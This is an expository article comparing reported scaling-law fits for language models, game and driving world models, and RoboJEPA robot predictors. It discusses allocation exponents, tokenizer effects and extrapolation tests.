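# Scaling laws for reinforcement-learning agents and world models: what the reported fits show

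## What the language-model laws claim and why agents are a harder case

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The main resources are model size (N), the number of parameters that training adjusts; data size (D), the number of inputs the model sees; and compute (C), the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For language models, these relations turned out to be power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. The power is called the exponent, and the multiplier in front of it is the coefficient. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent, so a developer can fit the line to small training runs and extend it to estimate how a large one should perform. Researchers disagree about whether equally dependable laws exist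 for agents, which act in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace, and for world models, which predict how such an environment will respond.

### Loss as a power of size, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the standard network design for text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Where only one resource held performance back, the loss followed

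L = (N₀/N)^0.076 for model size,

L = (D₀/D)^0.095 for data,

L = (C₀/C)^0.050 for compute spent as efficiently as possible,

where N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on how the text is cut into tokens. The exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent.

Training compute (C) depends on both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or C ≈ 6ND overall, so with fixed compute a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as N ∝ C^0.73,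 which leaves D ∝ C^0.27 for the data. On this finding, a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model bigger.

Kaplan and colleagues' laws fitted eight orders of magnitude of compute, but they also calculated that the laws must contradict each other at larger scales. If data grows with compute C only as C^0.27, a loss limited by data falls as about C^−0.03. Under the compute law, the loss falls faster, as C^−0.05, so it eventually drops below the lowest loss the data could support. They estimated that this would happen near 10^24 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, far beyond any run in the study.

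### The 2022 formula and the allocation exponent

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and wrote the loss as a single formula in both variables:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of text that no model can remove. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A loss of 1.69 is about the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens.

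The best model size for a budget follows from this formula by calculus. Since C = 6ND, the data size is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·(6N/C)^β

Gathering the powers of N on one side gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) · (C/6)^β

and taking the root gives N ∝ C^a with

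a = β/(α+β)

Here a is the allocation exponent, and data size scales as D ∝ C^(1−a). The balance condition in the derivation keeps the two penalties in a fixed ratio along the optimum, so the resource with the smaller exponent has to grow faster because its penalty shrinks more slowly. If α and β are equal, a is exactly 0.5. The rounded values above give 0.28/0.62, or about 0.45, and Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46.

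Substituting the best N and D into the formula shows that L − E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or roughly C^(−0.15). Kaplan's law has no term for the irreducible loss E, so comparing this exponent with Kaplan's 0.050 doesn't show that progress is three times as fast. In their own language-model fits, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026, *On the origin of neural scaling laws*) found that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily shrink an exponent to less than half its value.

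The disagreement over a looks slight until a budget grows. The table shows by what factor each resource should increase under the different fits.

| Fit | a | Parameters at 10× compute | Tokens at 10× compute | Parameters at 1,000× compute | Tokens at 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 155 | 6.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, equal scaling | 0.50 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 32 | 32 |
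| Hoffmann and colleagues, two-variable formula | 0.46 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 24 | 42 |

Later work has traced much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to experimental choices, such as whether the parameter count includes the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors.

### Three ways to find the best model size

The formula is only one route to the allocation exponent, and studies of agents have borrowed all three that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

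One method uses training curves. Researchers train models of many sizes, plot each model's loss against compute, and note which model has the lowest loss at each compute budget. These lowest points form the compute-efficient frontier. A straight line fitted to the model sizes along the frontier, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, has slope a. Hoffmann and colleagues used 1,500 budgets and found a = 0.50.

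An isoFLOP profile compares models of different sizes trained with the same compute. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports profiles for nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs. Within each budget, larger models were trained on fewer tokens so that every run used the same compute. Loss first fell and then rose as model size increased. The paper fits a parabola to each of these curves, takes its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fits a power law to the nine best sizes. Best model size grew with compute raised to the power 0.49, and resampling the data moved this exponent between about 0.46 and 0.53. The same method gave 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, so for text at least the exponent does not depend much on the data.

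The parametric fit, used in the derivation above, estimates E, A, B, α and β from all runs at once and computes a from them. It needs the least compute of the three methods but assumes the most. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, prefer the frontier method because it uses the best models as they are, but it requires training each model past the budget at which it is the best choice. Where that took too much compute, they used the parametric fit and acknowledged that it makes "a very strong assumption about the training curves". Barkeshli and colleagues report that the two-variable formula often fits significantly worse than other methods, and they would drop it.

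Hoffmann and colleagues then applied their exponent to the compute used to train Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. All three of their methods gave a much smaller optimal size for that compute, between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. According to the fitted formula, Gopher had too little training text for its size. Its size penalty is 0.05, its data penalty is 0.25, and its total loss is 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and its total loss is 1.94.

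Chinchilla's compute budget was nearly two hundred times the largest in the isoFLOP profiles, so it tested a long extrapolation, but only once. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales. They also note that their frontier bent slightly at high compute, which suggests that even smaller models might be best. Chinchilla's success shows that the exponent predicted the right direction of change, but doesn't establish its precise value.

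### Agents, world models and behaviour cloning

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number called the reward, which the environment returns after each action. Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. An episode is one run through the task, such as one play of a game level. The usual score is the mean episode return, which is the total reward per episode averaged over many episodes.

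Agents can also learn without acting during training, from recorded sequences of observations and actions, such as the screen images and controller inputs of people playing a game. Pearce and colleagues set out two tasks on such data, world modelling and behaviour cloning. A world model learns the probability of the next observation given the recent observations and actions, and an agent can use it to predict the results of actions before taking them. The model in *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of world models for robots, predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of the image itself. To plan, the system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. Behaviour cloning learns the probability of the demonstrator's next action given what the demonstrator has seen and done so far, which produces a policy that can act directly.

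Both of Pearce's tasks look much like language modelling once images and actions are cut into tokens, because each has a fixed dataset, a next token to predict and a cross-entropy loss. Kaplan and colleagues had already conjectured that their relations would extend to other generative tasks of this kind. They also asked whether a lower loss in language modelling means better performance at the tasks people care about. The same question is open here, since a world model with lower prediction error is useful to an agent only if it helps the agent act better.

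### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Reinforcement learning has no fixed body of data. An agent's experience changes as its policy changes, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. An agent that dies in the opening seconds of a level, for example, collects no data about the rest of it. Two agents of different sizes that have each taken a billion steps in a game may therefore have seen quite different parts of it, whereas two language models that have each seen a billion tokens of the same corpus have had equivalent training material. This undermines the assumption behind the formula L(N, D) that model size and data size can be varied independently.

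Agents also differ from language models in how their performance is measured. Cross-entropy has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's choices, and its minimum is a property of the text. A designer chooses an agent's rewards, by rule of thumb or from knowledge of the task, and equal increases in reward don't necessarily mean equal increases in skill.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, to illustrate why return may not improve smoothly with compute. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The episode ends there or when the agent is destroyed. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 takes some ability to aim and dodge, but an average of 15 or 20 takes little more skill than 10, so the curve of return against compute is uneven. Its shape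 depends a good deal on the scoring. If someone re-scored the same trained agents with a bonus of 50, the curve would change although no agent had become better or worse, and a power law that fitted one scoring would generally not fit the other.

An agent's return is also harder to measure than a language model's loss, which is computed at every step of training anyway. Researchers have to let the agent play many episodes to estimate its return, and results vary more between repeated runs than in supervised learning, so each point on an isoFLOP profile may need several complete training runs. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a language model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. If the profiles for agents are as flat around the best size, a little noise can move the apparent minimum a long way.

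### What it means for a law to hold

Zheng and colleagues distinguish the questions a developer asks before a large run, including how good the best achievable result will be and how to divide the compute between model and data. A performance law predicts the best result, and an allocation law gives the division of compute. A claim that "scaling laws hold" for agents may refer to either law, and one can hold without the other.

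In language modelling, Kaplan's performance law tracked the loss closely over a very wide range, but developers who followed the allocation law fitted alongside it trained models that were too large. At 10^21 FLOPs, the optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's allocation law and 2.86 billion under Hoffmann's frontier method. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of about each size, the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The performance law could still fit well because loss changes little with model size near the optimum, so a model of somewhat the wrong size still gets close to the lowest loss possible for its compute.

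In reinforcement learning, an allocation law can exist even where return follows no simple curve. Stretching or squeezing the scale of returns does not change which model size has the highest return at a given compute budget, as long as the order of scores stays the same. Hilton and colleagues use this fact in their measure, intrinsic performance, which replaces a return with the least compute needed to reach it. The measure cannot forecast the return from a larger budget, because its relation to compute is a power law by definition.

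A law can also hold in the sense that it passes an out-of-sample test. Researchers fit the law on small runs, write down its prediction for a run larger than any of them, and then carry out that run. This is a stricter standard than a close fit, because several curves may fit the same points and diverge beyond them. Zheng and colleagues treat this test as the main purpose of a scaling study and criticize earlier work on reinforcement learning for omitting it. They also criticize Kaplan and Hoffmann for this, which is too strong in Hoffmann's case because Chinchilla tested the allocation law at a larger scale, though only once.

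Researchers hold three views on whether the language-model laws extend to agents. The first is that the laws carry over to world models, although the exponents may change with the model's design. *RoboJEPA* and Pearce and colleagues support this view, and Pearce and colleagues extend it to policies trained on recorded behaviour. Hilton and colleagues hold the second view, that similar laws appear in reinforcement learning itself once performance is expressed on a suitable scale. The third view is that reinforcement learning follows other laws or no general one. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) finds regularities in quantities that have no counterpart in the language-model formulas, such as the number of learning updates per step of new experience. Zheng and colleagues argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments, although their own fits extrapolate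 well in two games.

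## World models trained on recorded gameplay

Researchers who expect the language-model scaling laws to carry over to world models reason that both are trained on the same objective. They attribute the power laws to next-token prediction on large, varied data, and think it matters little whether a token represents part of a word or part of a picture. Pearce and colleagues (ICML 2025) give the most detailed evidence for this view. They also argue that a lower loss should mean a more useful world model. A model might first learn basic shapes and colours, then textures and physics, and only later rare events and the behaviour of other players, so later falls in the loss would reflect knowledge that is harder to acquire.

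### Fits on 8.6 years of human play

The recordings come from *Bleeding Edge*, a video game in which two teams of four fight for control of parts of a map. Its developer, Ninja Theory, collected them from players between September 2020 and October 2022. They cover 60,986 matches on seven maps, or about 8.6 years of play, and pair the screen images with the players' controller inputs. Pearce and colleagues wanted a dataset this large and varied because small and large models may reach much the same loss when the environment is simple or a fixed policy generated the behaviour.

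A separate network, which stays fixed during the scaling runs, compresses each frame into tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The team chose the number of tokens per frame by inspecting images rebuilt from them. With 256 tokens, the images kept most of what matters in play but lost details such as an opponent's health bar, so the team built a second tokenizer that uses 540 tokens and a larger image. Another 16 tokens per frame record the controller inputs. A transformer modelled on GPT-2 receives ten frames with their inputs and learns to predict the image tokens.

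For each tokenizer, the team trained models of up to 206 million parameters and took the best size for each compute budget from the compute-efficient frontier. With 256 tokens per frame, the allocation exponent was 0.49, almost exactly Hoffmann's equal scaling of parameters and data. With 540 tokens it was 0.62, which means the best model size grows about 4.2 times when compute grows tenfold, instead of 3.1 times. The best 540-token model had 27 million parameters at 10^18 FLOPs and 110 million at 10^19. A parametric fit to the same runs gives 0.78, so the tilt towards larger models is better established than the exact exponent.

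Pearce and colleagues tested the 256-token fit by training an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute used for the fit. A model's training curve should touch the loss frontier at the compute budget for which its size is optimal. This run came closest to the extrapolated frontier at about 1.58×10^21 FLOPs, where its size and the number of tokens it had seen both agreed well with the allocation law. Its loss was still slightly above the predicted value. Pearce and colleagues suggest that better learning-rate and batch-size settings, which they could not tune extensively for so large a model, might close the gap. The test is a real extrapolation, but it is only one run. It can't show that 894 million was the best size for that budget without somewhat smaller and larger models trained on the same compute.

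Equal exponents also don't imply equal model sizes. By the relation C = 6ND, the 894-million-parameter model had seen about 295 billion tokens at the point of comparison, or roughly 330 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Hoffmann's frontier fit, extended to the same compute, gives a language model of about 3.6 billion parameters, four times as large. A developer who copied Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters because the exponents matched would have made the world model much too big. The coefficient has to be fitted to runs on the new data, even though the exponent carries over from language in this case.

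Pearce and colleagues describe their models as training in an infinite-data regime, where no example is used more than once. In practice they allowed up to four passes over the data, because experiments with language models had found that this much repetition makes almost no difference. The 256-token models learned from a single map, with about 1.1 years of play and 97 billion tokens, so by the same arithmetic the 894-million-parameter model must have been trained on the data about three times over.

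### How the tokenizer changes the exponent

The two experiments differ in more than the number of tokens. The 540-token models also used all seven maps, larger images and a different tokenizer design, any of which could have raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.62.

Pearce and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison on a single dataset, RT-1, which contains 14 days of people operating a robot arm. They trained five tokenizers of the same type, which turned each image into 16, 36, 64, 100 or 256 tokens. They then trained five small world models on the output of each tokenizer, with three repeats. The allocation exponent rose with the number of tokens per image, though the largest model had just under a million parameters, so this trend was measured at a much smaller scale than the *Bleeding Edge* fits. A similar check on a collection of books gave an exponent of 0.66 when each character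 was a token and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokens, which usually cover several characters.

So in both domains, a less compressed representation favours larger models. The reason is not yet clear. Pearce and colleagues expect each token to be easier to predict when more tokens describe the same image, which would reduce both the model size and the number of examples needed. They acknowledge that this argument does not show which would shrink faster. It therefore does not predict the direction of the effect.

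Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had earlier concluded, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, that the exponent was nearly universal. They trained transformers on web images, mathematics problems and about 100 hours of web video, and found exponents close to 0.7 in each case. They took this as a sign that data should grow only as about N^0.4, much more slowly than model size. The table gives the exponents from both studies.

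| Study | Data | Tokens | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Images of 8×8 pixels | 192 per image | 0.64 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Images of 16×16 pixels | 768 per image | 0.75 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Images of 32×32 pixels | 3,072 per image | 0.65 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Images of 64×64 pixels, compressed | 256 per image | 0.64 |
| Henighan and colleagues | The same images, less compressed | 1,024 per image | 0.70 |
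| Henighan and colleagues | Web video, compressed | 256 per frame | 0.71 |
| Pearce and colleagues | *Bleeding Edge*, one map | 256 per frame | 0.49 |
| Pearce and colleagues | *Bleeding Edge*, seven maps | 540 per frame | 0.62 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Books, GPT-2 tokens | – | 0.44 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Books, characters | – | 0.66 |

Pearce and colleagues read the older study as evidence that the tokenizer makes no difference, and they attribute their own finding to better methods. The older results contradict that finding less clearly than this reading suggests. The three rows for uncompressed images show no trend, but the picture changes along with the number of tokens. Only the two rows for 64×64 images compare the same pictures at different levels of compression, and the exponent rises from 0.64 to 0.70, the direction that Pearce and colleagues later found. A difference of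 0.06 without error bars is weak evidence for either conclusion.

Using 256 tokens per image gave an exponent of 0.64 in 2020 and 0.49 in 2024, probably in part because the two studies counted parameters differently. Henighan and colleagues left out the embedding table, as Kaplan had, while Pearce and colleagues included it. The same difference in counting also separates Kaplan's exponent from Hoffmann's. It doesn't explain the variation within the later study, where one team obtained both 0.44 and 0.66 from the same books while counting parameters the same way. In practice, an allocation exponent applies to a particular combination of data and tokenizer. The fits also can't be used to judge which tokenizer is better, because loss per token isn't comparable between tokenizers.

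### Fits for driving and other video

Driving is the other domain with large archives of recorded behaviour. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a world model with 6.5 billion parameters, trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Its developers fitted a power law plus a constant to models of between 0.65 million and 650 million parameters, all trained with less than a twentieth of the final model's compute. They report that the curve predicted the final model's cross-entropy on roads outside the training data with high accuracy, and they show the match in a plot. They give the form of the curve but neither its constants nor an allocation law, so nobody else can apply the fit. Pearce and colleagues, who present their work as the first study of scaling laws in world models, list *GAIA-1* with papers that typically compare a few model sizes and show that the bigger ones do better. They did publish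 an allocation law before *GAIA-1*'s developers, but *GAIA-1* already contained a performance law that had been tested on a model outside the fit.

*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) contains a complete fit. VaViM is a model that predicts image tokens from more than 1,700 hours of driving videos on YouTube, and its developers used Hoffmann's formula with these constants:

L(N, D) = 4.574 + 0.326/N^0.329 + 0.250/D^0.279

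The reported best number of video clips grows as N^0.962, which corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.51. The printed constants imply a slightly different result. Under the derivation for Hoffmann's formula, they give an allocation exponent of 0.279/(0.279 + 0.329), or 0.46, and the number of clips grows as N^1.18. Both allocation exponents are close to 0.5, the value for equal scaling.

The fit predicted the loss of a model with 1.2 billion parameters to within 0.003, or 0.06 per cent. Even a poor forecast of the part of the loss that scaling can change would give a small percentage error, because the irreducible loss of 4.574 makes up most of the total. The developers also estimated the five constants from only two model sizes, using checkpoints at a quarter, half and three quarters of the training data, so a wrong formula would be hard to detect.

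Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, had far more to go on, with over 200 runs of models between 1.6 million and 1.1 billion parameters. These are diffusion models, which generate video by turning random noise into images step by step. Training minimises the squared error in the predicted direction from noise to real footage, so the loss is no longer a cross-entropy. It still followed a power law plus a constant in model size, in the number of clips seen and in compute:

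L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955/C^0.154, with C in units of 10^12 FLOPs.

The exponent averaged 0.74 for the number of clips and 0.21 for model size. Because the exponent for clips is large, the penalty for limited training soon becomes negligible, after which only a larger model lowers the loss. Besnier and colleagues accordingly find that the best allocation shifts towards model size as the budget grows. They print no allocation exponent, but putting their two exponents into Hoffmann's formula gives about 0.78. This is a rough estimate, since they fitted the two relations separately, but it is far from VaViM's 0.46 to 0.51 on the same kind of footage.

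Besnier and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times the size of the largest in the fit. The compute law predicted a loss of 0.0753, and the model reached 0.0781, which they report as an error of 3.6 per cent. The improvement over the smaller model would matter more to a developer deciding whether to pay for the larger one. The 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 0.0828, so the law predicted a reduction of 0.0075. The actual reduction was 0.0047, about 63 per cent of that, even though the larger model was trained on 20 per cent more clips than the prediction assumed. Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to unstable training, which forced them to lower the learning rate partway through. Another possibility is that the exponent changes with scale. For robot world models, *RoboJEPA* reports better extrapolation from a curve that allows for such changes.

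Independent evidence shows that training settings matter a great deal for models of this type. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* that video diffusion models are more sensitive to batch size and learning rate than language models are, and that larger models need bigger batches and lower learning rates. They fitted power laws for both settings on models of up to 260 million parameters and confirmed the predictions on one of 1.07 billion. When they held the settings fixed instead, the resulting law for dividing compute between model size and data gave models that were too large. At the compute used for Movie Gen, a video generator with 30 billion parameters, their corrected law gave a model 39.9 per cent smaller for similar performance.

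Besnier and colleagues had only one fixed set of recordings and repeated it up to about four and a half times. To test whether this held the models back, they cut the footage available to a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55, while training it on the same total number of clips, counting repeats. The model saw each clip about 200 times, and its loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They call repetition up to roughly this level harmless, which is a little generous, because the increase is about 70 per cent of the reduction they got by more than doubling the size of the same model. Still, the increase was surprisingly small for a hundredfold cut in data, and the loss rose sharply only at 5.5 hours.

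### Whether a lower loss means better predictions

All these laws predict loss. Pearce and colleagues used their 256-token models to test whether a lower loss goes with better video. They took checkpoints from different stages of training and different model sizes, and had each generate 1,024 ten-second videos from a real starting frame and a real sequence of controller inputs. They compared these with the real recordings using two standard measures: FVD, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person. Both are lower for better videos. The correlation with loss was 0.83 for FVD and 0.77 for LPIPS. The only marked exceptions were two early checkpoints of the 894-million-parameter model.

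This is good evidence that a model's videos look more realistic as its loss falls. But the correlation covers checkpoints from all stages of training, so it partly reflects the difference between trained and barely trained models. The allocation law depends on a narrower comparison between models of different sizes that have had similar amounts of training.

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared validation loss with the accuracy of the generated frames. Video diffusion models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters were trained to show a small Rubik's Cube going through nine prescribed turns. The camera sees three faces, so a model has to track stickers that turn out of view and come back. A simulator provides the correct colours after every turn. Validation loss followed an approximate power law in model size and data. After 1.5 million training videos,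 the model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than the one with 70 million, but it showed all the visible stickers correctly in 3.67 per cent of the frames checked, compared with 41.00 per cent for the smaller model.

The large model eventually reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, using about thirty times as much compute as the small model needed to reach 44.6 per cent. At the smaller budget, the small model was the better choice for producing correct cubes. Within each model, a lower loss generally went with higher accuracy, in line with Pearce and colleagues' correlation. That relationship did not hold between models of different sizes, and an allocation law relies on comparing losses across sizes.

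The cube is an artificial task, and Guo and colleagues scored each checkpoint on only 100 videos, but the gap between 4 and 41 per cent is too wide to be explained by the small sample. A likely explanation is that the loss averages over the whole picture, so a wrongly coloured sticker adds little to it if the cube's shape and movement are right. A model with 2.8 million parameters that predicted the sticker colours directly, without any video, had the visible colours right after 20 turns in at least 94 per cent of cases, so the puzzle itself was not too hard.

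A world model's loss can miss small but important details. At 256 tokens per frame, the *Bleeding Edge* tokenizer drops the opponent's health bar before the world model receives the image. The loss compares only tokens, so it can fall while the health bar stays missing. For VaViM, the best model size depended on the measure. The largest of the three models generated the most realistic frames, but its internal features gave the worst results when used to label roads, cars and pedestrians.

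### What recordings leave untested

The loss of models trained to predict gameplay and driving footage follows a smooth curve, and the few larger runs that researchers have tried landed near the forecast. But these models all learned from finished recordings, and none had to collect its own experience as a reinforcement-learning agent does. An exponent of 0.49 for predicting human play therefore can't be used to predict how such an agent would perform. The result can change even when a model is trained on the same recordings with a different target. When Pearce and colleagues trained transformers on the 540-token images to imitate the players' inputs, they found that the optimal split of compute favored data over model size much more strongly.

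Some of the models are also less useful to an agent than the term "world model" suggests, because they don't take actions as input. *GAIA-1* and the *Bleeding Edge* models receive actions along with images, so they can predict the result of a particular action. VaViM predicts video without actions, and Besnier and colleagues added the car's path only after the scaling runs, so those fits measure how well a model continues a scene.

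For a model that takes actions as input, validation loss measures prediction accuracy only on the actions people actually took. An agent that plans with the model will also consider actions that people avoid, which are rare in the recordings. *GAIA-1* includes videos in which the model responds plausibly when the car steers out of its lane, which the expert drivers in the training data never did. These are selected examples, and the paper does not measure whether such predictions improve with scale at the same rate as the loss.

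The fixed amount of recorded gameplay also limits how far training runs can follow these laws. Under the 256-token fit, a run with ten times the compute of the 894-million-parameter model would need about 950 billion tokens, but four passes over the single map supply only 386 billion. All seven maps would be enough for that run, but not for another tenfold increase in compute.

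## Robot world models that predict in a learned feature space

A robot's planner has to estimate how close each possible action would bring the robot to its goal. It can do this without a picture of the future, using predicted features, the lists of numbers that a vision network produces to represent an image. Researchers call a model that predicts these features directly a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

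A team at Meta's FAIR laboratory and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, published the largest scaling study of such models, *RoboJEPA*, in October 2026. All of its models take the robot's actions as input, and the team had robots plan with them, which most of the gameplay and driving studies did not attempt. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), Terver, Yang and colleagues had examined how design, training and planning choices affect similar models. Their model for real robot data was much smaller, with about 229 million parameters, and used about 8,000 recorded trajectories. They did not fit scaling laws.

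### From camera frames to actions

The first of the system's three parts is V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder trained on video. It divides each camera frame into a 15 by 20 grid of patches and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers. The team kept the encoder frozen, so the scaling study varies only the second part, the predictor.

The predictor is a transformer, which the team trained in eight sizes from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the features from one or two cameras, the position of the robot's joints or gripper, and the robot's next action. It outputs the features of the next frame. To predict further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input. Training minimises the average absolute difference between predicted and actual features. Half of the training loss comes from single-step predictions and half from sequences in which the model continues from its own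 output, so that it learns to handle errors in its earlier predictions.

The third part is a planner, which receives one image of the finished task and converts it to features with the same encoder. On the real robot arm, it draws 4,096 random sequences of five actions and uses the predictor to estimate the features each would lead to. It keeps the 20 sequences whose final features are closest to those of the goal image, draws new sequences around them, and repeats this 10 to 15 times. The robot carries out the first two actions of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from new camera images. Each plan takes several seconds on multiple processors, even with the 8-billion-parameter model.

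The training data come from 23 public datasets and cover 12 robot platforms, from single arms to humanoids. They contain 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of robot activity, because several cameras often filmed the same movement. One collection, AgiBot World, supplies more than half of the video. Since the robots don't share an action format, the predictor has 26 small input layers, one for each combination of robot and format. The system's predecessor, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), planned in the same way but had learned its actions from a single dataset for one type of arm.

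### A power law whose exponent changes

The team measured each model's error over nine predicted steps, in scenes that the model had not seen in training. They used two test sets: DROID, with recordings of real Franka arms, and RoboCasa, a simulation of kitchens. The compute-efficient frontier followed what they call a second-order power law:

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

Fitted to the models of up to 2 billion parameters, the constants are:

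| Test set | E | A | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 0.218 | 7.96×10^−19 | 1.91 | 0.02308 |
| RoboCasa | 0.1709 | 1.66×10^−17 | 1.761 | 0.02105 |

The positive α does not mean that error grows with compute, because the exponent also contains −γ ln C. Subtracting the floor E and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C − γ(ln C)²

The slope on logarithmic axes is the derivative of this expression with respect to ln C:

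slope = α − 2γ ln C

If γ is zero, the slope is constant and the formula is an ordinary power law plus a floor. With the DROID constants, the slope steepens from −0.22 at 10^20 FLOPs to −0.43 at 10^22. The next table compares the formula's values for DROID with those of the plain power law the team fitted to the same models, L(C) = 0.182 + 108.8·C^(−0.151).

| Compute (FLOPs) | Slope, second-order law | Error, second-order law | Error, plain power law |
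|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | −0.22 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| 10^21 | −0.32 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| 10^22 | −0.43 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10^23 | −0.53 | 0.223 | 0.219 |

A steeper slope here means that each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the error above the floor. That share rises from 46 per cent between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs to 67 per cent between 10^22 and 10^23. The absolute improvement shrinks from 0.032 to 0.011 because less of that error remains.

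The two formulas agree closely up to 10^22 FLOPs and then diverge. The plain power law's slope can't steepen, so it fits the same points with a lower floor and a slower approach to it, which leaves more room for improvement at large scale. At 10^24 FLOPs, about ten times the compute of the largest run, it predicts an error of 0.208, which is below the second-order law's floor. The second-order law's extra parameter therefore raises the predicted error at large scale, even though it makes the slope steeper.

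The formula also can't hold at every scale. Below about 9×10^17 FLOPs, the DROID slope becomes positive, which would mean that more training makes the model worse. The smallest runs used 2×10^19 FLOPs, so this doesn't affect the fit, but it suggests that the formula applies only over a limited range of compute and isn't a general law of feature prediction.

### Forecasting the larger models

The team fitted four formulas to the smaller models and compared the formulas' forecasts with 33 checkpoints of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The formulas were the plain and second-order power laws, a "broken" power law whose slope changes smoothly from one value to another, and a "unified" law with separate terms for model size and data.

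| Formula | Mean error of forecast, DROID | Mean error of forecast, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken power law | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law did best on both test sets. On DROID, its curve falls by only about 0.010 between 10^22 FLOPs and the largest run, at 9.5×10^22, so a mean error of 0.0006 is small even compared with that improvement. By contrast, the error of Besnier and colleagues' law for driving video was more than a third of the improvement it predicted.

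The test is weaker than it looks, because the team used the held-out models to choose the formula. Choosing the best of four candidates this way tends to make its error look slightly lower than it would be on a new model, and there was no run larger than the held-out models to check it on. The extrapolation is also fairly short, at most about ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

The forecasts also don't establish that the slope keeps steepening. For DROID, the broken power law bends near 3×10^19 FLOPs, at the bottom of the measured range, and has an almost constant slope well above that point. It forecast the large models nearly as well as the formula whose slope keeps steepening. For RoboCasa, the fitted bend lies at 2.6×10^36 FLOPs, thirteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so the data were evidently not enough to locate it. Formulas that are hard to tell apart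 on the present evidence would therefore predict quite different slopes for a run a thousand times larger.

RoboJEPA reports a performance law but no allocation exponent, and the one formula that treats model size and data separately gave the worst forecast on RoboCasa. The best models on the frontier at 10^21 FLOPs have between 300 million and 1 billion parameters. This is a rough guide, but a developer can't use it to calculate how to divide a larger budget between model size and data.

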